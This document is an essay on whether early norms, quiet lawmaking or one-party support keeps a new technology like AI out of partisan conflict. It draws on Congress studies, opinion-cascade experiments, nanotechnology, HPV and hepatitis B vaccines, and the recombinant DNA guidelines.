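A public campaign for early norms draws attention to a technology, which gives politicians a reason to take sides. Some people therefore want lawmakers to act quietly, before many voters have noticed the subject. Others think advocates fear partisan division too much, because one committed party can pass laws that two lukewarm parties would never agree on.

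### Laws that few people notice

In a June 2021 essay for the newsletter Slow Boring, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias gave the name "Secret Congress" to the lawmakers who strike deals on little-covered subjects while famous bills stall. They argue that members of the two parties cooperate on these deals because few people are watching. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute says in *The Best-Kept Secret in Washington* (Kosar and Guida, 2026) that, despite its name, this Congress works mostly in public, on matters such as raising veterans' benefits to keep up with inflation.

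Voters increasingly judge members of Congress by what they think of the president, so the opposition party has good reason to deny the president a popular, well-known success. A law that hardly anyone has heard of does the opposition little harm. The political scientist Frances Lee made a related argument in *Dividers, not uniters*, which covers the Senate from 1981 to 2004. She argued that the parties tend to move further apart on an issue when a president champions it, because a success helps the president's party and may hurt the other.

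One of the essay's examples is hydrofluorocarbons, the chemicals that replaced CFCs. In December 2020 Congress ordered cuts in their use and authorized $35 billion for clean energy research, and supporters avoided presenting either measure as climate legislation. Less than two years later, 27 Republican senators voted against the treaty amendment on the same chemicals. The contrast suggests that avoiding the climate label may have reduced Republican opposition, but the 2020 measures were part of a huge spending package, so nobody had to vote on them separately.

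Privacy during negotiations may also help. In *Congressional Transparency*, Lee (2019) told a House committee how Henry Waxman, a Democrat, and Thomas Bliley, a Republican, negotiated new rules on pesticides in food. Each trusted the other not to reveal his concessions if the talks failed. They announced the whole deal at once, when farmers, food companies, environmentalists and consumer groups already supported it. It passed both chambers unanimously in 1996. Lee argues that leaks let lobbyists attack one piece of a bargain before anyone can see the rest. Cameras also encourage members to address voters instead of each other.

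### Does attention cause the division?

Prominent laws pass with somewhat less support from the minority party, though the difference is smaller than the Secret Congress idea might suggest. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examined votes on laws enacted from 1973 to 2016. In the House, average minority-party support for new laws was above 71% in every Congress, and for landmark laws it was 66%. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, which extends the record to 2022, found that majorities of both parties had supported more than 80% of all laws and 64% of important ones since 2012.

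These figures leave out the bills that failed. Divided government and the Senate filibuster block most bills that only one party wants, so the laws that pass would be largely bipartisan even if the public followed them all closely. Important laws also don't always get heavy news coverage.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, with a bill getting little coverage because the parties already agree on it. On the political scientist Matt Grossmann's podcast, Mary Layton Atkinson said that important laws get five times as much news coverage when they pass by slim majorities, which may be because reporters look for conflict. Another guest, John Lovett, described how coverage can also make agreement harder. Reporters look for new voices, ordinary members use the attention to push their own versions of the bill, and party leaders struggle to bring everyone back together.

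The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Jochim (2012), in *The Making of Partisan Issues*. Jochim compared congressional votes on six issues, including crime, defense and education, between 1980 and 2004. The effect of attention depended on whether voters trusted one party much more than the other to handle the issue. In Jochim's estimates:

*change in partisanship for each extra point of attention = 0.41 − 0.03 × D*

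Partisanship is the difference, in percentage points, between how Democrats and Republicans in Congress voted. Public attention is the percentage of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem. Its effect on partisanship depends on the size of the more trusted party's lead. Each extra point of attention increases partisanship by 0.26 points when that lead is 5 percentage points, but reduces it by 0.34 points when the lead is 25. The effect changes direction at a lead of about 14 points, though the estimates rest on only 89 observations. Contrary to Lee's argument, presidential attention had no significant effect.

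Jochim's explanation is that a distrusted party hurts itself by continuing a public fight that it is losing. In 1995 House Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Education. By 1998 they trailed Democrats by 20 points on which party would handle education better, and by 2000 education was the top issue of the presidential campaign. Republicans moved toward the Democrats' position, and in 2001 large majorities of both parties passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which greatly expanded the federal role in schools. In 2015 Congress replaced it with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which Bazelon and Yglesias list as a quiet success, so Congress has reached agreement on schools both with and without much public attention.

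Jochim found that attention divides the parties when voters don't trust one party much more than the other, which is usually the case on subjects they have barely heard of. None of the six issues Jochim studied was a new technology, but if the pattern carries over, there is a reasonable case for staying quiet in a technology's first years.

### The trouble with quiet deals

Leicht, who applies the Secret Congress idea to AI, suggests that companies and advocates of regulation should use their political spending to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while. Leicht takes seriously the objection that this delays the public's say, but replies that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first, and voters can then judge the result. Many experts on digital minds also prefer quiet institution-building to public campaigns.

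That answer works only if voters can still change the result. Advocates of early norms hope their rules will become hard to reverse, so by the time most people hear of a rule, it may be too late to reject it easily. Lee's defense of private bargaining doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't support hoping that the public won't notice. Lee wants Congress to make its votes and the effects of its laws easy for the public to find.

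Quiet deals may also fail to bind newcomers, who made no promises and may never have heard the reasons for the compromise. The pesticide law is still in force, but the unanimous vote did not settle how officials would apply it. In 2015 President Barack Obama's Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending the use of the insecticide chlorpyrifos on food crops. In 2017 the agency's new head, appointed by President Donald Trump, refused to do so. People also rarely organize to protect a law they don't know about, so one that passes unnoticed may have few defenders.

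Another risk is pseudo-consensus, where agreement on a weak measure hides disagreement about what should follow it. Some state AI laws may be examples. Negotiators who want to avoid a public fight have a strong incentive to choose a weak measure, and agreement on it is little evidence that the parties would accept a demanding one.

Staying quiet doesn't help if advocates work with only one party. A comment on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on AI governance, argues that advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, and that the administration's adoption of some of them was enough to create lasting Republican opposition. Public attention can also protect a policy. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives popular opposition much of the credit.

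Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety advocates may not succeed unless they win over a wider public. Leicht replies that a mass movement needs simple, fixed demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Leicht also accepts that quiet deals can't deliver some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs to AI, which would need public pressure.

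### One committed party

People who accept partisan support argue that consensus is weak because it is easy to praise an idea that offends nobody and then ignore it. A party that adopts a cause can give it votes, money, sympathetic officials and a place on the agenda. Even when it is out of power nationally, that party can block repeal in the Senate or pass its own laws in the states it controls.

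In Congress, though, a party can seldom pass its program alone. The University of Maryland, summarizing further findings by Curry and Lee, reports that majority parties pursued 254 policy priorities over about thirty years and achieved only 10 clear successes (4%) without support from the minority party and its leaders. An advocate who gives up on the other party therefore needs a rare kind of legislative success, and then needs the law to survive.

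The Affordable Care Act of 2010, or Obamacare, is the best example of a partisan law that lasted. It extended health insurance to millions of people, and no Republican voted for its final passage. When Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2017, they tried to repeal it and failed. Lovett points out that they agreed on getting rid of the law but not on how. The compromise between House moderates and conservatives could not pass the Senate. Republicans removed the penalty for going without insurance later that year and cut Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, in 2025, but the law's main structure remained.

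Public attention probably helped save it. If coverage makes a bill harder to pass, it should also make repeal harder. Atkinson's research on same-sex marriage is consistent with this. As the fight over banning it dragged on in the early 2000s, people became less willing to support a ban, although their views on whether such marriages should be legal stayed steady.

By contrast, Republicans cut back the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats had passed in 2022 without a single Republican vote. Much of the investment that the credits encouraged went to districts with Republican representatives, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to protect them. Nearly all of the 21 then voted for a tax law that ended the credits for electric cars and home solar panels within months and phased out those for wind and solar farms. The same Republican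 majority kept the part of the 2022 act that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices.

The health law may have lasted because it had been paying for people's insurance for three years when Republicans tried to repeal it, and they needed a replacement for those who would lose coverage. Much of the energy law may have been repealed because ending its credits required no replacement and saved money that Republicans wanted for tax cuts. Most safety rules would be easier to abolish than health insurance, because few people would notice an immediate loss. A party could also present the repeal as a saving for business.

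Votes from both parties don't guarantee that a law will last. In 1988 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to expand Medicare to cover catastrophic medical costs. Many older people objected to paying for the new benefits, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

A partisan fight also reduces public support for a bill. In two experiments, Atkinson described to people a Democratic bill to increase school funding and the Republican objections to it. Some read that lawmakers were trying to compromise, while others read that the bill had set off a partisan brawl. Those who read about a brawl were more likely to think that lawmaking was broken, and many people, including Democrats, turned against the bill even if they liked what it would do. A party that forces through an AI safety law might therefore lose some of the public support that made the law attractive.

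### Four points of disagreement

The arguments for early norms, party competition, quiet lawmaking and partisan support differ on four points of fact.

1. **Are the parties' sides accidental, and can anyone move them early on?** If chance and a few early politicians decide which party takes which side, a small effort at the start could matter a great deal. If each party's existing causes and allies decide it, advocates can do little more than prepare.
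2. **Does a rule survive once its subject becomes partisan?** If strong rules usually do, advocates should worry less about division and more about what the rule requires. If they don't, even a good law may last only until the next change of government.
3. **Do early norms keep a technology out of party politics, or does something else?** Cheap substitutes, public indifference or an even split within each party could produce the same calm. Where they do, advocates of early norms are taking credit for an easy case.
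4. **Does a consensus hold when new groups enter, or when enforcement falls more on one party?** A few scientists or committee leaders can agree on a rule that later has to govern people they never consulted. Even a rule with neutral wording may burden one party's supporters more than the other's, and that party then has a reason to attack it however early and widely people agreed to it.

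## Experiments on how new issues acquire party sides

Each political issue develops only once, so it is hard to tell from history whether chance and a few early voices decide which party takes which side of a new issue. In an experiment, researchers can start the same issue several times with different people and see whether the parties end up on the same sides.

### The same issues in ten worlds

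*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 4,581 Americans, with Democrats and Republicans recruited in equal numbers. In the first, 2,271 people said whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few existing opinions and the parties barely differed.

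Each participant was randomly assigned to one of ten separate groups, or "worlds". In two of them, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, a statement appeared in blue if the Democrats who had already answered were more likely to agree with it, red if the Republicans were, and purple if both were equally likely to agree. Each new answer could change the color the next person saw. Participants knew nothing about the other worlds.

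One of the statements was about student character. In every world, the first person saw it in purple because nobody had answered yet. In world 7 it became a Democratic position, with most Democrats agreeing and most Republicans disagreeing. In four other worlds the sides were reversed, although the wording was identical and the people differed only by chance. If the first few Democrats in a world happened to like the statement slightly more than the first few Republicans did, it turned blue. The color then made later Democrats more likely to agree and later Republicans more likely to disagree, which kept it blue.

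On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Across pairs of the eight worlds, the more supportive party differed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

The party labels also made the divisions much larger. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average party gap was 29 points in the worlds with labels and about 10 points in those without. Among weaker partisans, it was 21 points with labels and 8 points without. No single statement produced a statistically significant gap in the two worlds without labels.

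The researchers compared two possible predictors of which side each party took. One was the issue's own appeal to each party, which they measured in the worlds without labels. The other was the party gap among the first ten people to answer in each world.

| Predictor of the later party gap | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The issue's own appeal | *r* = 0.18 | *r* = 0.69 |
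| The first ten answers | *r* = 0.67 | *r* = 0.42 |

In the first experiment, the first ten answers account for about 45% of the variation in later party gaps, and the issue's appeal accounts for about 3%. These shares are squared correlations. The paper gives the correlation for appeal as 0.43 in one place, which would raise appeal's share to 18%, still well below that of the early answers.

Unrelated issues also became linked. In world 3, Republicans favored statements about great books, obedience and gas engines, while Democrats favored those about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. In world 3, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to think life would be better in a hundred years, but in world 8 they were more likely to think so. Someone who saw only one of these worlds could easily have invented a theory for why the opinions belonged together.

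In the second experiment, the issue's own appeal predicted the sides better than the first ten answers did, the opposite of the first experiment's result. The 2,310 participants saw the same statements and labels, but before giving their own opinion, they picked the most plausible reason for their party's position and then guessed which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100 for guessing correctly. The researchers expected the prize to make people rely more on the labels. Instead, 38% of the guesses went against the labels, probably because the first task had made people think about which party the issue suited.

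Macy and colleagues conclude that which side each party takes is unpredictable when social influence is stronger than an issue's own appeal. They accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on subjects such as reproductive rights. The condition about social influence limits how far the first experiment applies to real politics, where commentators and politicians constantly explain why an issue belongs to one party. AI regulation also doesn't start out neutral, because the parties already disagree about regulating business.

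### What the ten worlds leave out

The experiments are better evidence about which side each party takes than about whether the parties take sides at all. In the eight influenced worlds, everyone saw a party label on every statement unless the parties were exactly tied or nobody had answered yet. With real issues, somebody has to create that label and get people to notice it, and for most issues nobody does.

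The labels also didn't show the size of the difference. A statement turned red whether Republicans were one point more likely to agree or forty. The researchers chose this design partly so that one person's unusual answer would do little to weaken an early lead. They also argue that it is realistic, since people usually know which party supports something but not how popular it is within each party. But the design gave small, accidental differences an unusually good chance of growing.

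Participants saw no leaders, news reports or campaigns, and they couldn't talk to each other. Macy and colleagues think conversation would have made the influence much stronger. Leaders might have made the outcome more predictable, though, because they are not a random sample of their party. The political figures whose cues matter in Zaller's theory usually already have causes and allies when a new issue arrives, as Sanders and Hawley did with AI.

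A more basic gap for advocates of early norms is that none of the worlds began with a rule that both parties had already accepted. A direct test of the window hypothesis would tell people in some worlds that leaders of both parties had endorsed a rule, let the labels change as before, and then check whether those worlds divided less. The existing result shows that a small early push can change which party supports something. That would not help most people who want AI safety to stay nonpartisan very much, because the party gap is just as wide whichever party is in favor.

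### A division that didn't come

Some researchers expect people to divide over a new technology even if nobody tells them what their party thinks. Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, studied what he calls cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks to fit the values of one's group. People who admire free enterprise, for example, find it easier to believe that industry is safe. In the 2000s Kahan and others tested this on nanotechnology, making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Over 80% of Americans in their study had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

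*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,862 adults in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new medical treatments, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant a more favorable view.

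The researchers had also measured people's values. "Hierarchical individualists" were more comfortable than most with social rank and wanted people to be left to look after themselves, while "egalitarian communitarians" favored equality and collective responsibility. Among people given only the definition, the two groups' ratings were similar, at 2.65 and 2.73 respectively. Among those who read the balanced information, the ratings were 2.81 and 2.57, so the same two paragraphs had apparently moved the groups in opposite directions.

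This result is modest for such a bold theory. The groups ended a quarter of a point apart, and the 350 people who read the information were spread across four types of values. Liberals and conservatives also moved in opposite directions, but liberals started slightly more favorable than conservatives and ended slightly less favorable, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The experiment found a division by values but only a hint of one by party. Republicans and Democrats both had ratings of 2.66 without the information, and 2.74 and 2.62 respectively with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

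The researchers nevertheless thought a public conflict was likely. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) wrote in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, but that better communication could prevent this. They also noted that their experiments took place in artificial conditions. John Gastil, one of the researchers, expected attitudes to divide as the technology became more prominent (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*).

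Public opinion didn't match the forecast. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analyzed answers about six scientific subjects from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Conservatives were less likely than liberals to support stem cell research or worry about climate change, and both gaps were wider among people with more scientific knowledge. On nanotechnology, political outlook made no detectable difference among the 832 people analyzed, and those with more education or scientific knowledge were no more divided. Religious fundamentalists, however, viewed nanotechnology less favorably.

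The survey data come from 2006 and 2010, so they can't rule out a later split. But in 2017, Drummond and Fischhoff still described nanotechnology as having caused some controversy without becoming part of America's larger social conflicts.

Gastil's condition may explain the failure. Nanotechnology never became a prominent political issue, so most people had no reason to form the opinions that participants formed in the experiment, where they had to read about the subject and take a position. A forecast about AI based on the same kind of experiment would have the same weakness, although AI already gets far more public attention than nanotechnology did.

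### Two vaccines

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix. US states responded very differently to the vaccines against them. In the 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that all children get the hepatitis B vaccine, and states steadily added it to the shots they required for school. In 2006 the CDC recommended an HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it, and all but one refused.

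*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reports that about 90% of children were getting the hepatitis B vaccine while legislators fought over the HPV vaccine. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series.

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, attribute the difference to how the HPV vaccine reached the public. Its manufacturer, Merck, sought fast-track approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which limited the vaccine to girls at first because only cervical cancer was serious enough to justify the faster review. Even before approval, journalists anticipated a cultural conflict over giving girls a shot against a sexually transmitted disease, and *Time* soon wrote about a "promiscuity" vaccine.

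Merck then paid for a national campaign to get state legislatures to require the shot. The company worked through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives distrusted because of its positions on abortion and sex education. It also donated to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered the vaccine for schoolgirls in 2007. After reporters uncovered the payments, Texas legislators overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it, and Merck ended its national campaign.

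The hepatitis B vaccine had drawn less political attention. Legislatures had long let public health boards decide which shots schools should require, so few politicians had to vote on the vaccine and lobbyists had little reason to publicize it. Parents usually heard about it from a pediatrician they had chosen themselves. Kahan and Landrum believe the HPV vaccine could have been introduced the same way. Some religious groups had promised not to oppose its approval if legislatures didn't make it compulsory, and regulators didn't approve it for boys until three years after they approved it for girls. But by waiting, Merck might have lost its lead over GlaxoSmithKline, which was developing a rival vaccine.

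A simpler explanation is that the HPV vaccine made parents think about their daughters having sex. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group at Yale, calls this kind of explanation "not wrong" but "incomplete". It argues that parents could have raised the same objections to the hepatitis B vaccine, which also protects against a sexually transmitted disease.

The vaccines differ more than that reply implies. Hepatitis B can also pass from a mother to her baby at birth, so doctors can recommend the vaccine for newborns without mentioning sex. Kahan and Landrum point out that over 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had been vaccinated against hepatitis B at the height of the HPV dispute, but many had probably had the shots as small children. The HPV vaccine was meant for girls approaching adolescence because they might soon become sexually active.

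Kahan's own experiments also give some support to the simpler explanation. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to think the HPV vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, and egalitarians tended to think the opposite. Balanced information pushed them further apart. So the subject could divide people somewhat even without Merck's campaign.

Perry's order suggests that early movers don't always decide which side a party takes. Perry was a prominent Republican, popular with religious conservatives, and among the first politicians to act on the vaccine. He supported making it compulsory, but Texas conservatives didn't follow him. The news of Merck's contributions may have discredited him, but existing beliefs about sex and parental authority probably mattered too. The case resembles the second of Macy's experiments more than the first.

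The two explanations are compatible. The subject gave people something to disagree about, and the girls-only approval and public campaign to make the vaccine mandatory made the disagreement much harder to contain. Comparing two vaccines that differed in several ways can't show how much each contributed. Rhode Island offers a little support for Kahan and Landrum's explanation, since its health officials used the usual administrative process to require the HPV vaccine from 2015.

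For the window hypothesis, how a rule is adopted may matter as much as when. States began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine years after it became available in the 1980s, through boards that rarely made the news, as people who favor quiet lawmaking would recommend. Legislatures took up an HPV vaccine requirement within a year of that vaccine's approval and voted on it publicly, and the earlier start didn't prevent a dispute.

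The quiet route didn't permanently protect the hepatitis B vaccine from a decline in use. *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026) discusses records of more than 1.3 million American infants. In 2022, 79.8% of newborns got the vaccine within a day of birth, but the rate began to fall in mid-2023. *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that about a third of newborns went without it in the first half of 2026.

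Federal advisers dropped the recommendation to vaccinate every newborn in late 2025, and a judge temporarily blocked that change in March 2026. Vaccinations had begun falling more than two years before the advisers acted, a decline Masters links to parents' growing hesitancy about vaccines. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes a wider shift in federal policy toward fewer routine childhood vaccines and more individual choice, along with rising exemptions from school requirements. These figures show that about three decades of routine acceptance can weaken before officials withdraw their support, but they don't show whether Democratic and Republican parents behaved differently.

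### Warnings given in advance

If a dispute is likely, advocates could try to prepare the public for it. Toby Bolsen and James Druckman tested this in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), using carbon nanotubes, a product of nanotechnology, and fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Some participants in their national survey experiments read about a scientific consensus in favor of the technology. Others also read a claim that politics influences scientific work and so makes it hard to know what evidence to believe. Some of them received a warning beforehand to disregard this kind of claim, and others received a correction afterwards.

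The claim about politics undid the effect of the scientific consensus on support for the technologies. Warnings countered the claim more reliably than corrections, although corrections also helped, especially when the researchers had encouraged people to form an accurate opinion. This result favors acting early, at least in communication. But the experiment dealt with doubt about science, and neither party had taken a side. A warning could preserve people's trust in the evidence and still fail to preserve their support once their own party's leaders opposed the technology.

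A careless warning might even start the dispute. In another experiment, the Cultural Cognition Project showed people a message that linked doubts about childhood vaccines to "anti-science" attitudes. Its readers showed signs of dividing over vaccines as Americans already divided over climate change and legal marijuana. Kahan criticized journalists for making a similar link between vaccine refusal and disbelief in evolution and climate change. Advocates who say that one party is about to turn against AI safety could cause the same problem by giving voters a party cue.

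### People who break the pattern

People's views on a new issue may depend more on who makes an argument than on the argument itself. In one of the nanotechnology experiments that Kahan and Rejeski describe, participants read arguments from invented policy experts and tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When experts with each set of values appeared on both sides, participants' views moved closer together. Kahan found much the same with the HPV vaccine. Participants with different values moved furthest apart when each side's expert had the expected values, and the division disappeared when the experts took unexpected positions.

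A newer experiment measured how long such effects last. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue that mattered to them and write down their position. Each then briefly discussed it with an AI chatbot that had been told to play a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and opinion separately, which is difficult with human partners because the two usually go together.

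People in the comparison group talked to a chatbot that shared their party and their opinion. The table shows how much two unexpected combinations of party and opinion reduced polarization relative to that group, as a percentage of the average level before the conversations.

| Chatbot's role | Difference in warmth toward the two parties | Perceived distance between the parties on the issue |
|---|---|---|
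| Other party, agrees | 11% lower | 19% lower |
| Own party, disagrees | 7% lower | 9% lower |

Talking with a member of the other party who agreed with them made people warmer toward that party, while talking with a member of their own party who disagreed mainly made them cooler toward their own side. Neither conversation changed people's views on the issue, and participants found these unexpected conversations less satisfying.

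At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey. Nearly all the effects had disappeared, except that people who had met a dissenter from their own party still saw that party as further from their own position.

This gives less reason to hope that "surprising validators" can keep an issue from becoming partisan. A Republican senator who backs an AI safety rule might persuade Democrats and Republicans that they are closer than they thought, but the effect of one speech would probably fade within weeks. Kim and colleagues studied issues that people already cared about, and used a chatbot rather than a politician to deliver the message. On a new technology, where people know less about what each party thinks, an unexpected supporter might have more influence, and so might the first politician to attack the rule.

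## Recombinant DNA: a laboratory norm that lasted

Biologists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to splice together genes from different organisms. They then put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the DNA every time it divides and can sometimes use it to make a useful protein, such as insulin.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, led the team that built the first such hybrid in 1972. Within a year other scientists had found a much simpler method, and people kept calling Berg to ask for materials. In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg recalls callers who were planning "some kind of horror experiment" and had never thought about the risks. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might produce toxic, cancer-causing or antibiotic-resistant organisms until the experiments could be discussed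 at an international meeting. Some scientists disagreed with the request, but Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) found that everyone complied.

### Matching containment to risk

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 150 people came, nearly all scientists, and they spent much of the four days disagreeing. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be personally liable for an accident. The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and almost everyone accepted it in the morning, though James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, voted against it.

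The central rule in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. The statement set out four levels of containment.

| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
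| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a very dangerous germ resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

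Some experiments were to wait because no existing laboratory could contain them. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The statement also said that protection should be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more.

A new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued on June 23, 1976. They applied only to research that NIH paid for. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grants and most companies followed them voluntarily. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to formal regulations partly because they were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy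 over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

### Cambridge and Congress

On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, had told reporters that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Many people already connected gene splicing with engineering human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces this link to debates of the 1960s.

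The council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research and later extended it by four months. It appointed a board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist, who heard more than 100 hours of testimony. They recommended allowing the research under rules based on the NIH guidelines, and the council agreed in February 1977. The dispute was between the city and its universities and had little to do with political parties.

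National politicians had been interested since Asilomar. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the scientists there had been making public policy in private. In 1975 Kennedy and two Republicans proposed a commission to study new biomedical science. Their bill passed the Senate the next year but died in the House. More bills followed after NIH issued its guidelines. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists 16 from 1977 and 1978. Democrats sponsored all of them, and six had Republican co-sponsors. Democrats held large majorities in both chambers and their committee chairmen controlled which bills advanced, so the Democratic sponsorship is weaker evidence of a party divide than it looks.

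Kennedy's main bill would have created an 11-member national commission, most of them non-scientists, to license laboratories. Universities and biologists lobbied hard against it. One of their objections, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, was that it would give lay people too much power over individual experiments. Kennedy gave up on the bill in the fall of 1977, and The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) attributed his decision to the scientists' campaign.

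The House bill was milder. Zimmerman explained in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that it would have extended the NIH safety requirements to private laboratories for two years. Members argued mostly about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Harvard wanted them to, after its experience with Cambridge, and helped set up a lobbying group called Friends of DNA. In 1978, Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* that Kennedy supported cities' right to set tougher rules, which put him at odds with Harvard, a university in his own state.

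None of the 1977 and 1978 bills reached the floor of either chamber, so nobody can say exactly how the parties would have voted. The Harvard Crimson's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill* reported that the committee's chairman settled the clause on local rules by voice vote, even though Marc Marks, a Pennsylvania Republican, had called for a roll call. Marks and five Democrats then signed a dissent from the committee's report, according to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Recombinant DNA Act* (1978). One of the five was Henry Waxman, who later negotiated the pesticide law.

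The House bill stalled partly because the committee's chairman was feuding with the chairman of the subcommittee that wrote it, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Both men were Democrats. The division in New York didn't follow party lines either. Each party controlled one chamber of the legislature, which passed a restrictive bill in 1977. Governor Hugh Carey, a Democrat, vetoed it after biologists lobbied him.

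### Looser rules and a different committee

Berg complained in 1977 that recombinant DNA had become "politicized." Within about a year, the pressure for a law was fading. In early 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies that had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. NIH eased its guidelines that December and twice more in 1980. In 1981 it exempted most experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used.

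Critics suspected that NIH wanted looser rules in place before Congress could write stricter ones into law. NIH denied this and said it had begun the revision before the bills then in Congress existed. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, objected that NIH had no program for measuring the risks, so the lack of reported harm was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. King had a point in 1978, but after nearly five decades of use, the early fears look exaggerated.

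The rules nearly became voluntary. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, and another biologist proposed turning them into a code with no penalties. The advisory committee considered several versions of the proposal and voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

In 1978 the government added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology, and a former congressman later became chairman. Fredrickson had worried that lay members wouldn't understand the science, but he came to believe that they helped calm the politics. As fear of laboratory accidents declined, the committee began reviewing experiments that put new genes into people, a shift that *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* dates to 1983 and 1984. In 2019 NIH ended those reviews too, renamed the committee, and asked it to advise on emerging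 biotechnology in general.

The 1976 guidelines survive mostly as a procedure. Institutions that take NIH money still have to classify experiments by risk, match the containment to it and send many of them to a local biosafety committee. A few experiments also need NIH approval, including copying genes for the deadliest toxins and making germs resistant to drugs that doctors need to control them. The scientists had worried about both in 1974. For most other work the guidelines now require little. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, but it also makes recombinant DNA an easy test of whether early norms last, because the rules became less burdensome every few years and the people they restricted had less and less reason to attack them.

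### Why the parties never divided

Recombinant DNA does not appear to have become a partisan issue in the United States, though the evidence is thin because there are no floor votes or long series of polls to examine. The best evidence is that both parties had politicians who supported regulation and politicians who opposed it.

The early norm deserves some of the credit. Cambridge and Congress had detailed guidelines to work from when they took up the subject, and both the city's ordinance and the House bill mainly applied them to more laboratories. Without the guidelines, politicians might have argued about whether to allow the research at all. But Spivak and colleagues think the release of the guidelines probably also caused the rush of bills, because it showed legislators that the technique was already in use. Watson came to regard the whole effort as a mistake that had frightened people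 for nothing.

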